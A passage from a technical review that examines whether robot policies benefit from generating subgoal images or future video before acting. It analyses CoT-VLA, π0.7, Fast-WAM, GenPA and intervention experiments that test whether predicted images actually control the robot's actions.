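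dVLA succeeds in 96.4% of attempts on LIBERO, compared with 89.8% for a version that predicts only actions. That version lacks both the subgoal image and the text, so the comparison does not show what the picture contributes. The paper also reports a lead of 27.4 points over CoT-VLA, but its table has CoT-VLA's scores shifted by one column. With the correct average, the lead is about 15 points.

### Text before and after the picture

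In a network that has learned to write, text can also connect the picture to the action. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, presented such a model in June 2026. ThinkingVLA first generates a forward text about what the scene should look like next, then one or more future images, then an inverse text about how to get there, and finally the actions. With *f* for the forward text and *v* for the inverse text, the steps are:

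p(f, g, v, a | o, l) = p(f | o, l) · p(g | o, l, f) · p(v | o, l, f, g) · p(a | o, l, f, g, v)

For the carrot, the forward text might state that the gripper should close around it. The inverse text, written after the picture, might state that the gripper must first move down and to the left.

Robot recordings contain no such texts, so Lu and colleagues generated them with a vision-language model. The model received the current frame and the real later frame, and produced up to 60 words for each text. The inverse text also had to name a basic action, such as "approach", "grasp" or "lift".

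ThinkingVLA generates the texts and image codes with a vision-language model, and the actions with a separate, smaller transformer of 300 million parameters. The smaller transformer uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that gradually turns random noise into an action chunk. The two models share attention in every layer. The action tokens can attend to the camera images, the instruction, both texts and the future images, but none of these can attend to the actions, so the future images cannot depend on the actions as they can in dVLA.

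The direct path is still available, and the inverse text adds another. If that text is correct, for example "grasp the carrot from above", the model can generate the actions from it without using the picture. The picture may still affect the actions, since the inverse text draws on it, but then only through a few dozen words. Training also leaves out the forward and inverse texts at random, so that the robot can skip them to save time.

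Lu and colleagues tested the full model and versions with parts removed on five real tasks, with 20 attempts each. The full model succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 79% without the forward text and 70% without the inverse text. The version with only the picture succeeded in 67%, about the same as the 69% for a version with only a short written sub-step. The comparison doesn't include a version with both texts and no picture, so it doesn't show what the picture adds to the full model.

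### Two ways to feed in the picture

ViGAR, a world action model from October 2026, again divides the work between a planner and an executor, but both are trained from the same pretrained world model, which has 16 billion parameters (Gong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation*). The planner edits the camera image to show the end of the current sub-task. The executor receives this subgoal image and generates the actions together with a short video of the next movements towards it.

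Gong and colleagues make two corrections to the planner's training. The last frames of one sub-task often look like the first frames of the next, which can lead the planner to repeat a sub-task the robot has just completed, so they use the next subgoal as the target for those last frames. They also give the area around the gripper more weight in the loss, because most of the picture is background that hardly changes. With both corrections, the average success rate was 74.5%. Removing either one lowered it by about two points, and removing both lowered it to 62.5%.

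The world model has two branches that exchange information through attention. The reasoner handles language and the content of pictures, and the generator produces images and video. The subgoal can therefore enter the executor by two routes. On the semantic route, a vision encoder turns the picture into features that represent its content and passes them to the reasoner. On the image-latent route, a different encoder compresses the picture into a form from which a decoder can rebuild the pixels and passes it to the generator. The generator also receives the current camera image in this form.

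Gong and colleagues compared the routes on 50 simulated tasks for two robot arms, using real goal images so that faults in generated ones would not affect the result. They trained all versions on the same 2,500 recordings of uncluttered scenes.

| Route for the subgoal | Success in clean scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoal | 76.6% | 21.8% |
| Semantic features | 78.4% | 23.5% |
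| Image latents | 78.9% | 45.4% |
| Both | 82.2% | 41.3% |

In the randomised scenes, the semantic features added less than two points, while the image latents added more than 23. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the latents' pixel-level detail, and a gripper plausibly depends more on an object's exact position than on its identity. But the test changes both the type of feature and where it enters the network, since the semantic features go to the reasoner and the latents to the generator. The latents may do better partly because they arrive next to a camera image in the same format, which makes the two easy to compare. π0.7 passes its subgoals through an ordinary vision encoder and still benefits from them on some tasks, so the result may not apply to every architecture.

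The absolute scores in this test are also a poor guide to ViGAR's overall performance. The finished system reaches 67.0% in randomised scenes with generated subgoals, compared with 45.4% here with real ones, so the finished system and the model tested here must differ in more than whether the subgoal images are real or generated.

### Subgoals that are never pictures

If the action step needs only features, the model can predict those instead of generating an image. *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this using DINOv3, a pretrained vision network whose weights stay fixed. DINOv3 converts the current camera image into a grid of features *u*, and the frame at the end of the action chunk into a grid *u_T*. The subgoal is the model's prediction of *u_T*.

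The first stage of training needs only video. An encoder receives the current and later grids and summarises the change between them in a short vector *z*, called a latent action. A decoder then reconstructs the later grid from the current grid and *z*. Because *z* is too small to hold the whole later scene, it mainly encodes what changed. For robot data, *z* must also help predict the gripper's later position, so that it represents movement and not just a change in appearance. Earlier methods usually discarded the decoder after this stage, but Chen and colleagues keep it because it has learned to predict what a scene will look like after a given change.

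In the second stage, a vision-language model learns to predict the latent action without the future frame. With hats marking predicted values, the system then works in three steps:

ẑ = prediction from the camera image and the instruction
û_T = decoder(u, ẑ)
a ~ p(a | o, l, u, û_T)

The decoder runs only once per chunk. Chen and colleagues measured 187 milliseconds for one prediction, compared with 4,482 milliseconds for LingBot-VA, which generates future video. π0.5, an ordinary VLA that does not predict the future, took 220 milliseconds, but it is a larger model.

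This design also removes the mismatch between training and use, because the action step receives the predicted subgoal in both. The real future features serve only as the target for the prediction. However, the action loss could then change the predicted features so that they help the actions but no longer represent a future scene. Chen and colleagues prevent this by blocking the action loss from adjusting the subgoal prediction. Without the block, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 96.4% to 94.2%.

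The action step can still bypass the subgoal, and much of the benefit remains even when the action step doesn't receive the subgoal. A plain version, with neither the latent actions nor the prediction of future features, succeeded in 91.0% of attempts on the same suite. Training with both predictions but hiding the subgoal from the action step raised this to 94.6%, and making the subgoal available raised it to 96.4%. The second increase is about 9 attempts in 500, so it could be partly chance.

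With this design, a person cannot check the subgoal by looking at it, because it is a grid of DINOv3 features rather than an image. Zhang and Wu (2026) rebuilt LaWAM from separable modules in *ACROSSWAM1.0* and trained an extra decoder to turn the features into images. These images do not affect the robot's actions. The decoder can also introduce errors, so a faulty image does not prove that the subgoal was faulty.

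LaWAM also cannot build on an image editor already trained to depict requested changes. Its decoder learned from about 3,000 hours of robot video and 1,500 hours of first-person human video. Chen and colleagues report that it has trouble with strong camera movement, and with details such as the fine folds of a towel, which are rare in this data.

LaWAM may also lose information because of how it predicts the latent action. An image generator samples, so different pictures can show different grasps. LaWAM predicts a single latent action and is trained to minimise the squared error. If the demonstrations contain two grasps from the same starting position, the prediction with the lowest error is the average of their latent actions, which may match neither grasp. The action step can still choose between the grasps, but the subgoal would not help it choose.

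*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (August 2026) drops the future scene as well. Its network generates a sequence of latent actions together with the motor commands and never expands them into a predicted observation. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against going this far. LaWAM's success rate was 96.4% with the decoded subgoal and 95.2% when they removed the decoder but kept the training on latent actions. They argue that a latent action describes a change in general terms, and that the decoder determines what this change means for the particular robot and scene.

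## Does generating the image first improve performance, and why could it?

A predicted subgoal image adds no information about the scene beyond what the camera image contains. For example, if a carrot is stuck to the table but looks loose in the camera image, the predicted image cannot reveal that it is stuck.

Averaging over the pictures turns any two-step system into a one-step policy with exactly the same behaviour, and *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes world action models in this averaged form. This shows that a suitable one-step policy exists, but a network of limited size may be unable to learn it from limited demonstrations or to compute it in a single pass. Generating the picture first could help with these limits in at least four ways.

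### What a picture could add

One way that generating the image first could improve performance is by using knowledge from image pretraining. An image generator trained on web pictures may be able to depict "the object I would use to eat soup" even if no robot demonstration contains this phrase. It can draw the gripper holding a spoon, and the policy then only has to reproduce what the picture shows.

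Another possible explanation is extra computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of work in each run, and CoT-VLA runs its large network 256 times to generate the image before it predicts any action. Later runs can build on the results of earlier ones. If this were the whole explanation, a meaningless sequence of the same length might help just as much. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues report a control experiment that tests this.

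The picture could also commit the policy to one of several valid movements. Suppose half the demonstrations grasp the carrot at the thick end with the gripper turned left, and the other half grasp it at the tip with the gripper turned right. CoT-VLA predicts all its action tokens at once, so if it samples position and rotation separately, they match only half the time. A generated picture shows one grasp, which both predictions can follow. A policy that generates the whole action chunk by diffusion or flow matching benefits less from the picture, because it can learn which positions and rotations belong together.

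Finally, the picture gives the network more to learn from in each training example. In CoT-VLA, an action chunk has 70 tokens of 8 bits each, or 560 bits, while the picture has 1,024 codes of 14 bits each, or 14,336 bits. Most of those bits describe a background that hardly changes, but to predict the rest, the network must represent which objects move and where they go.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

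| Explanation | Does the robot need the picture while acting? | Where the gain should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Image pretraining | Yes, if the knowledge is in a separate generator | Unfamiliar objects, wordings and robots |
| Extra computation | Yes, or another sequence of similar length | Tasks that are hard to solve in one pass |
| Commitment | Yes | Tasks with several valid movements |
| Training signal | No | Tasks with few demonstrations |

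### CoT-VLA against OpenVLA

Fu and colleagues compared CoT-VLA with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that predicts actions directly, and with Diffusion Policy, which they trained from scratch for each test. Each LIBERO score is the average of three runs with 500 attempts per suite.

| LIBERO suite | Diffusion Policy | OpenVLA | CoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78.3% | 84.7% | 87.5% |
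| Object | 92.5% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| Goal | 68.3% | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Long | 50.5% | 53.7% | 69.0% |
| Reported average | 72.4% | 76.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6% improvement over the best earlier VLA. This is a relative gain (81.1 divided by 76.5), and the difference is 4.6 percentage points. The table also contains an error, because CoT-VLA's four suite scores average 83.9%, not the listed 81.1%. The other two systems' averages are correct. If the suite scores are right, the lead is 7.4 points. Either way, the largest gain is on the long tasks.

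This lead cannot be attributed to the generated image alone. Unlike OpenVLA, CoT-VLA starts from the pretrained model VILA-U, learns from video of human hands, and predicts ten actions at a time instead of one.

A second experiment uses the same pretrained model throughout. On the Spatial and Goal suites, Fu and colleagues started with a plain VLA built on VILA-U, then added action chunks, then full attention among the action tokens, and finally the subgoal image. Each addition raised the success rate on both suites, so the image helped, but so did two changes unrelated to images. The last step also combines two changes, training on the image loss and generating the image when acting. The experiment doesn't separate their effects because it has no version that trains on the image loss but skips the image when acting.

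The real-robot results on Bridge-V2 are closer:

| Test (10 trials each) | SuSIE | Octo | OpenVLA | CoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table | 30% | 35% | 75% | 65% |
| Changed object height | 10% | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar instruction | 20% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Choice between two objects | 40% | 40% | 75% | 70% |

OpenVLA outscores CoT-VLA on two of the four tests. Over all 40 trials, CoT-VLA scores 61.25% and OpenVLA 58.75%, a difference of one trial. CoT-VLA also had a training advantage because Fu and colleagues fine-tuned it further on Bridge-V2 alone but ran the published versions of the other systems. They attribute its two losses to failed grasps caused by action chunking, not to faulty subgoal images. They may well be right, because the arm executes ten actions without a new photograph, but they give no count of the failures.

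The abstract also claims a 17% lead in the real world, which presumably comes from a third set of tests on a Franka arm, with a separate model for each of six tasks and 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. CoT-VLA had the highest average there too. Diffusion Policy did best on tasks with a single instruction, such as "put corn in bowl", but fell behind when the robot had to use the instruction to choose among objects. This fits the idea that pretraining matters most when the task depends on understanding the instruction, but Octo and OpenVLA also did better than Diffusion Policy on those tasks, and neither generates an image.

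CoT-VLA's LIBERO score was strong in early 2025 but is now far behind. *GenPA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven other recent policies with averages between 96.8% and 99.4%. The lowest is OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that does not generate subgoal images. OpenVLA's successors have therefore gained about 20 points without them, several times CoT-VLA's former lead.

Scores on LIBERO are so high that the benchmark can hardly distinguish one design from another. OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy score within two points of one another on it. LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera position, lighting, background and other conditions across about 10,000 test cases, still separates them. When Deng and colleagues ran all four models on LIBERO-Plus, the scores ranged from 70.2% to 85.9%.

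### The same policy with and without pictures

π0.7 allows a cleaner comparison, because the finished policy runs with or without subgoal images. The weights, training data and action chunks stay the same, so any difference comes from supplying the generated images while the robot acts. Ai and colleagues made this comparison on several kinds of task, and the results vary a great deal.

The images helped π0.7 follow unusually worded requests. π0.7 and its predecessors all succeeded on simple requests such as "pick up the spoon". On requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", π0.7 did better than its predecessors even without images, and better still with them.

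Generated subgoal images made the biggest difference on a task that reverses a pattern in the training data. The robot data collected for this task only shows food moving from the fridge to the microwave. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the generated images were critical for success. This is likely because the scene alone is enough to predict the direction in those recordings, so the policy learns to rely little on the words. A future frame always adds some detail about the next movement, so the policy learns to use it more. An image of the food going back into the fridge can then override the learned pattern when the instruction alone cannot.

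But π0.7 also improved on the earlier models in another test, where the robot had to overcome a habit from its demonstrations and put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Ai and colleagues do not describe the images as necessary for this improvement.

The images also improved towel and shirt folding on a pair of UR5e arms. The folding data came mostly from smaller, lighter arms, and none came from the UR5e. People who steer the smaller arms often approach the cloth at an angle, while π0.7 grasped it vertically on the larger ones. Ai and colleagues suggest that the image generator can work out by analogy what a good grasp looks like on the new robot. With images, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten experienced operators, who had not folded shirts with this robot before, reached 80.6% and 90.9%. These figures don't measure how much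 the images helped, because they compare π0.7 with people rather than with π0.7 without images.

Generated images also helped on kitchen tasks for which the team had collected no robot data, such as loading an air fryer or toasting a bagel. A person coached the robot through each task with instructions like "open the air fryer". With coaching alone, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, and adding generated images improved its results further.

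On short new tasks, however, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, the version with images did about as well as the version without. An image therefore doesn't help just because a task is new. If the policy can already connect the instruction to a suitable movement, an image of the outcome adds little.

Most of this pattern supports the pretraining explanation. Adding pictures also adds a second model, almost three times the size of the policy, with its own knowledge from web images and video. When an instruction is worded unusually, the policy might not need that knowledge in the form of a picture. A language model could rewrite "the object I would use to eat soup" as "the spoon", and Ai and colleagues do not compare their images with this simpler remedy. Rewording is a less convincing substitute for images in the folding test, where the difficulty is how the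 new arms should grasp the cloth.

### Training on the future without generating it

If the benefit comes from the training signal, the robot should keep it when the model no longer generates the future. Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM to test this. They started from Wan2.2-5B, a pretrained video generator, and added a network of about one billion parameters that produces the actions. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

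L = L_action + λ · L_video

The video loss measures how well the model predicts future frames, and λ sets its weight. The attention mask lets both the future frames and the actions attend to the current camera image, but it stops the actions from attending to the future frames, so the action network never learns to depend on them. When the robot acts, the software runs the video network once on the current image and skips the future frames.

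Yuan and colleagues compared this design with two versions that do generate the future and one that never trains on it. They tested all four on LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

| Version | Trains on future video | Generates the future when acting | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 98.5% | 90.6% |
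| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| No video training | No | No | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Dropping the video loss lowers scores by 4.1 points on LIBERO and 8.0 on RoboTwin, while dropping only the generation step lowers them by at most 0.9 points on LIBERO and not at all on RoboTwin. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the three versions with it did far better, with similar results. Of those three, the video-first version succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished the task faster.

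Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main value of video prediction may lie in what the network learns from it during training.

The averages on RoboTwin are similar, but the results on individual tasks differ widely. In the standard scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded in 90% of attempts at pressing a stapler, and the video-first version in 50%. For placing a can in a basket, the rates were 71% and 37%. The version without any video training reached 80% and 72% on these two tasks, so generating the future seems to have substantially hurt performance on them. But the video-first version beat Fast-WAM by 12 points on placing a stapler on a pad and by 14 on placing a mouse on one. Without the stapler-pressing and can tasks, it would be about one point ahead of Fast-WAM on average. Tasks picked out after the fact are weak evidence, but they suggest that run-time prediction helps on some tasks and hurts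 on others, rather than having no effect.

The result is also narrower than the question in the paper's title, *Do World Action Models Need Test-time Future Imagination?* All four versions start from the same pretrained video generator, so the experiment doesn't measure what that pretraining contributes. The test tasks also appear in the training data, and training for RoboTwin's randomised scenes included 25,000 randomised demonstrations. π0.7 gained most from pictures when the wording, the direction of the task or the robot was unfamiliar, and Fast-WAM's experiments include no comparable test. Fast-WAM's action network also uses flow matching, so it can choose one of several possible movements without a picture showing which to make.

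Run-time prediction can also be useful when a separate program uses the prediction. Policies trained on stationary objects often continue towards an object's old position after it has moved. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* measures this on a task with two bottles. When the bottles moved after the robot had executed 24 actions, but before either gripper touched one, the success rate fell from 100% to 66.7% for Fast-WAM and to 72.9% for ImageWAM. The paper's method adapts both models to predict observations and actions further ahead, and uses the prediction to estimate when the grasp will happen. A tracking program then estimates where the object will be at that moment. The paper reports consistent improvements over the methods it compares against. These improvements also depend on new measurements of the object's motion and on edited camera images,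 so they do not show that prediction alone would have helped.

### Image generators that produce no image

Two other systems start from an image generator but do not generate a finished picture when the robot acts. *ImageWAM* trains an image-editing model to predict a future frame. In use, it passes the intermediate results that the model's attention layers store while processing the edit to the action network, without decoding the frame into pixels. The policy therefore still benefits from some of the computation that goes into an image. ImageWAM scores 98.4% on LIBERO.

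GenPA goes further by leaving future prediction out of training as well. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2 klein, an image generator with 4 billion parameters, and added a network of 19 million parameters that converts the generator's features into actions. In a separate training pass, the generator learns to turn the current camera image into a depth map, which shows how far away each visible surface is. When the robot acts, the generator runs once on the current image, without producing a depth map or a future scene. GenPA reaches 99.1% on LIBERO, though this figure comes from the same test used to select the best saved version. Three separate training runs averaged 98.9%.

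To find out which visual exercise is most useful, Deng and colleagues trained versions of GenPA with different targets and tested them on LIBERO-Plus:

| Visual target in training | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Surface orientation now | 71.7% |
| Depth now | 76.7% |
| Depth in the future | 74.5% |
| Camera image in the future | 77.1% |
| Depth now and camera image in the future | 77.4% |

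Predicting the future image helps, but estimating depth in the present scene helps almost as much, so the training signal does not need to come from the future. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the best versions mean little. In a second comparison, with three runs each and different image settings, the averages were 79.5% with no visual target, 82.3% with present depth and 81.8% with the future image.

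The two training targets help with different changes, however. In the single-run comparison, predicting the future image raised success by 17.9 points when the background changed, while predicting present depth raised it by only 1.8. When the instruction was reworded, predicting present depth raised success by 8.0 points and predicting the future image raised it by 1.7. Averaging these results can therefore make the two targets look interchangeable.

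*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes the resulting design choice as whether to use predicted futures as an input when the robot acts or mainly for training. For familiar tasks, Fast-WAM and GenPA are good evidence for using them mainly for training. They do not show that this can replace what a large separate generator adds to π0.7 on unfamiliar tasks, because neither study tests the kinds of request or change of robot on which π0.7 improved.

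### Is a picture too indirect for precise movement?

Even a correct picture has to be translated into motor commands. If a camera image of 256 by 256 pixels covers 60 centimetres of table, each pixel spans about 2.3 millimetres, so a small error in the picture could matter when the gripper has to close on a thin handle. The picture also shows the colour of the tablecloth in as much detail as the position of the fingers. *ImageWAM* similarly argues that video uses capacity on details irrelevant to the action and that errors in long predictions can mislead the policy.

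One response is to make the intermediate step describe movement instead of appearance. PILOT, the model in *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026), passes motion features and features from the current camera image to its action step. It predicts future frames only during training, as an extra task, so the robot doesn't need a future image to act.

Robot policies can do precise work without generating a finished goal image. Deng and colleagues tested four policies on unplugging a USB connector and inserting it into another port, with 50 attempts in each of three conditions. In the standard scene, GenPA and ImageWAM both succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 74% for π0.5 and 68% for Fast-WAM. None of the four generates a finished goal image, so the test cannot show whether one would have helped or hurt performance.

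In CoT-VLA and π0.7, the action step receives the current camera image as well as the generated one, and in π0.7 it also receives the robot's joint positions. A generated image that shows roughly which grasp to use can be enough if the action step can work out the last few millimetres from the other inputs. π0.7 also generates wrist-camera views, where the gripper and the object fill more of the image.

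Subgoal images also have an advantage in training, because an image generator can learn from video without motor commands. This matters most when the robot has no demonstrations of the task, as with shirt folding on the UR5e. That task requires a sequence of precise grasps, and the generated images improved π0.7's performance on it, so they helped with fine manipulation despite being indirect.

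## Does the image control the action?

If a network can read the instruction directly, a higher success rate does not show that its actions depend on the generated image. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for written reasoning, which is functional if it improves performance and faithful if it accurately reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The same could be true of a subgoal image if learning to generate it improves the network's features but the actions still depend mostly on the instruction.

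### Three claims

The statement that a subgoal image controls the action can mean three different things:

1. The image correlates with the action.
2. Removing the image changes the action.
3. Changing what the image shows changes the action accordingly.

Correlation between the predicted image and the action is the easiest to observe. If the image shows the gripper closing on a carrot, the gripper usually does so. *GreenWAM* (2026) measures this kind of agreement in a world action model that predicts a short video together with each action chunk. After the robot executes the chunk, the software compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones. In successful attempts in familiar scenes, the mean squared pixel error of the predictions was about one-ninth of the error from simply copying the last frame. Successful attempts also tended to have more accurate predictions, especially in randomised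 scenes.

One of the failures shows why this agreement is weak evidence of control. The robot left some blocks in the wrong order, and the predicted frames showed the same wrong order. The predicted video may have caused the mistake. But the network generates video and actions together, so the actions may equally have shaped the video, or a misreading of the instruction may have led to both. The link with success is also weak evidence, because an unusual scene can make both prediction and movement harder.

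Removal experiments are more informative. *GR-MG* compares its policy with versions trained without the text or without the goal image, and both do worse. But these versions were trained separately, so they can differ in everything they have learned. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* tests GR-MG with and without a goal image. With text alone, GR-MG succeeded at a single CALVIN task in 59.0% of attempts, compared with 73.1% when it also received a goal image from the paper's own generator. For chains of five tasks, the rates were 0.2% and 30.9%.

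The picture clearly contributes something here, but removing it cannot show what. A network trained with a picture may do badly without one simply because an input is missing. In CoT-VLA, removing the picture would also remove the computation used to generate it. Both effects could occur even if the actions don't follow what the picture shows. Testing whether they do requires changing the picture's content without removing the picture.

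### The replacement test

The test keeps the camera image *o* and the instruction *l* fixed and replaces the subgoal image *g* with a different one, *g′*. The change in the action is:

D(g, g′) = average distance between a and a′, where a ~ p(a | o, l, g) and a′ ~ p(a | o, l, g′)

Many policies sample their actions, so two draws can differ even when the picture is the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) controls for this when comparing instructions by starting action generation from the same random noise under each one. The same precaution works for pictures. An image generator can also depict one task in several ways, so it helps to include a second correct picture and check that *g′* changes the action more than switching between the two correct pictures does.

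A large D shows that the picture affects the action, but changing the picture might only have made the arm unsteady. The test therefore also needs to measure direction, such as whether the gripper moves towards the object in the new picture, and outcome over whole attempts. The action comparison uses a single frozen moment, because once the arm moves differently, the camera images differ too. For the outcome comparison, both versions start from the same layout, and the software supplies the altered kind of picture at every cycle of the altered version.

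Suppose a red bottle and an eggplant lie on opposite sides of a pot. The instruction is "put the red bottle into the pot", and the robot does this reliably when it uses the subgoal images it predicts. The experimenter then replaces each of those images with a picture of the gripper moving the eggplant, but leaves the instruction unchanged.

| What the arm does | What it would show |
|---|---|
| It puts the eggplant into the pot | The picture determines the choice of object, even against the words |
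| It moves the bottle exactly as before | The picture has no visible effect when the words already identify the object |
| It moves the bottle, but with the grip shown on the eggplant | The picture influences how the arm grasps, but not which object it takes |
| It hovers between the two, or drops what it picks up | The picture affects the movement, but the movement does not follow its content |

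The success rate for the bottle alone would fall to zero whether the arm reliably moved the eggplant or knocked over the pot every time. The experimenter therefore has to count how often the arm moves each object.

The choice of scene can also affect whether a policy follows its instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a related experiment across 21,350 simulated attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that does not generate subgoal images. The experiment kept the starting scene fixed, replaced the instruction with one from another task, and checked the final scene against the goal of every task in the suite. The policy followed the new instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where one scene supports ten different goals, but ignored it in LIBERO-Spatial, where the placement of the objects already predicts the task.

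A second policy, trained on all four LIBERO suites together, showed the same pattern when the instruction was unreadable. It succeeded in 82 to 86% of attempts on Spatial and 100% on Object, but only 10% on Goal. The same network can depend heavily on an input in one scene and hardly at all in another. If the eggplant never went into the pot in the training recordings, the arm might repeat a movement from training and move the bottle, regardless of the picture or the instruction.

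### When the controller never receives the words

SuSIE's controller receives no text, so its action distribution does not depend on *l* once *g* is given:

p(a | o, l, g) = p(a | o, g)

This controller responds to the eggplant picture in the same way whether the user asked for the bottle or the eggplant. So if the robot starts from the same scene and reliably moves the bottle on one instruction and the eggplant on another, only the picture can explain the difference. The picture therefore controls the choice of task by design, and no replacement test is needed to show this.

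The arm may still not reach the pictured state. The controller could miss the grasp, or rely on the camera image alone if the training recordings of a scene always continued the same way. It also needs data to learn to follow a picture. *GR-MG* reports that its policy often had trouble following the generated goal image accurately when uncaptioned recordings were left out of training.

In CoT-VLA and π0.7, the instruction also reaches the action model directly, so the robot could move the bottle on command even if the subgoal image had no influence. Seeing it do so therefore proves much less than it would in a system without this direct path, and only an intervention can show that the image controls the choice.

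### Real goal images in CoT-VLA

Zhao and colleagues replaced CoT-VLA's generated images with real ones to learn how much the robot would benefit from better images. They gave a Franka arm two long, unfamiliar tasks: moving a green scallion to a book with apples on its cover, and moving a green cauliflower to a book with a bear on it. For each task, they recorded one demonstration and took real goal images from it. They then ran five trials with the model's generated images and five with the real ones.

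| Task | Generated goal images | Real goal images |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% (1 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Second | 0% (0 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that better image generation could directly improve robot performance. Across both tasks, the robot succeeded in one of ten trials with generated images and five of ten with real ones, a difference of only four successes. If the type of image made no difference, a random division of the six successes between the two groups would still put at least five in the group with real images about 7% of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the real images helped, but it is too small to give a usable estimate of how much. The 40-point difference on each task is imprecise because one trial changes a success rate by 20 points.

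A larger sample would not fully settle whether the image controls the action, because the real images showed the same task that the instruction named. If the generated images were confusing enough to disrupt the action step, replacing them with clear photographs would raise the success rate even if the words determined which object the robot picked up. The real images also came from a successful demonstration, so they showed the steps in a workable order, which the model may have been unable to produce on an unfamiliar task.

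Even so, the result is evidence that CoT-VLA's predicted images affect the robot's movement. With the same weights and instruction, the robot appears to have done better when the content of the images improved.

### Altering the future in a world action model

The most thorough intervention on predicted futures is in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026), a study led by Samsung researchers. Tang, Wang and colleagues built several world action models in the same framework and varied which parts of the model could read which others. The models represent the scene as latents, compressed feature maps that a decoder can turn into frames. One slot holds the current frame and two hold the predicted future.

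Two pairs of models allow a matched comparison, because the relevant difference within each pair is whether the action tokens can attend to the predicted future. In the first pair, one model generates video and actions jointly, while the other predicts each separately, based on the current scene. In the second, one model lets video and action tokens attend to each other, while the other lets video tokens attend to action tokens but not the reverse.

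Tang and colleagues tested the models on RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid with two dexterous hands carries out 24 tabletop tasks similar to those in its 24,000 training demonstrations. They also trained versions on LIBERO and tested them under the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus. The models that could use the predicted future when choosing actions scored 16.1 and 14.9 points higher than their counterparts on LIBERO-Plus, but 2.3 and 4.0 points lower on RoboCasa-GR1.

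These figures qualify the earlier result from Fast-WAM, which uses the design with separate prediction. Yuan and colleagues found that skipping future prediction at run time reduced performance only slightly, but they tested on tasks from the training data. The RoboCasa-GR1 results agree with theirs, whereas the LIBERO-Plus results suggest that access to the predicted future becomes valuable when conditions change.

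As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison of separately trained policies cannot establish what happens inside one of them. They therefore took the two models whose actions read the future and altered the future latents while the robot was acting. The slot for the current frame stayed as it was. They used two kinds of change:

- Noise: the program mixes each future slot with fixed noise at a strength of 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, and keeps the mean and variance of each feature channel the same.
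- Reversal: the program swaps the two future slots, so that the later state comes before the earlier one. It does this for the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising steps.

At the strongest settings, the effects were very different:

| Change to the future latents | Measure | RoboCasa-GR1 (familiar) | LIBERO-Plus (changed conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Change in actions | under 1% | under 1% |
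| Noise | Success | no substantial change | no substantial change |
| Reversal | Change in actions | 2.3 to 2.4% | 12.8 to 14.4% |
| Reversal | Loss of success | 6.1 to 11.1 points | 24.2 to 32.4 points |

The losses under changed conditions appeared in nearly all tasks and all types of change. Tang and colleagues conclude that the predicted future affects the actions mainly through its order in time, and that the policies largely tolerate damage to its exact content. The first half of this conclusion has good support. The weights, the instruction and the current frame were the same, so the altered future must have caused the difference in the actions. These models therefore use the prediction when choosing actions, not only during training.

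The model's tolerance of noise does not show what it would do with a clean picture of the eggplant. At a strength of 0.50, part of the original prediction is still in the mixture. A blurred picture of a hand holding a red bottle still shows a red bottle, and the bottle's rough position may be all that the action tokens require. A model that generates video and actions jointly by diffusion also routinely processes noisy, half-finished futures, so it has probably learned to work around noise.

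Reversal is closer to a change of meaning, because a film of a hand reaching for a cup then shows the hand pulling back. If the actions followed the reversed film, the arm should tend to move the other way. Tang and colleagues report how much the actions changed but not in which direction, so the losses may have occurred because the arm followed the reversed future or because the input disrupted its movement, since training never includes futures in the wrong order. The two settings also use different robots and tasks, so the changed conditions may not be the only reason for the larger effect on LIBERO-Plus.

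Two other results from the study suggest that order matters. A model that strictly alternates between generating frames and actions had the best LIBERO-Plus score of the six main designs, at 77.3%. When Tang and colleagues kept the frames in order but let every action read the whole predicted video, the score rose to 79.8%. They also trained models on DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, and compared the predicted actions with the recorded ones on tasks held out from training. The alternating model predicted 53.8% of the action values to within 0.1 on a normalised scale, compared with 51.8% for the model with separate prediction. No robot moved in this test, and the two models differ in more than their access to future frames.

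These findings are hard to apply to subgoal images. SuSIE, CoT-VLA and π0.7 give the action step a single future moment, so there are no future frames to reverse. The only remaining order is between the present and the subgoal, and Tang and colleagues did not alter the present. If the benefit of a predicted future lies mostly in the sequence of its frames, a single subgoal image may offer less of it. Content may also matter more when there is only one picture. The study used models of moderate size, and Tang and colleagues note that some effects could change with much larger ones.

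### The same question for written reasoning

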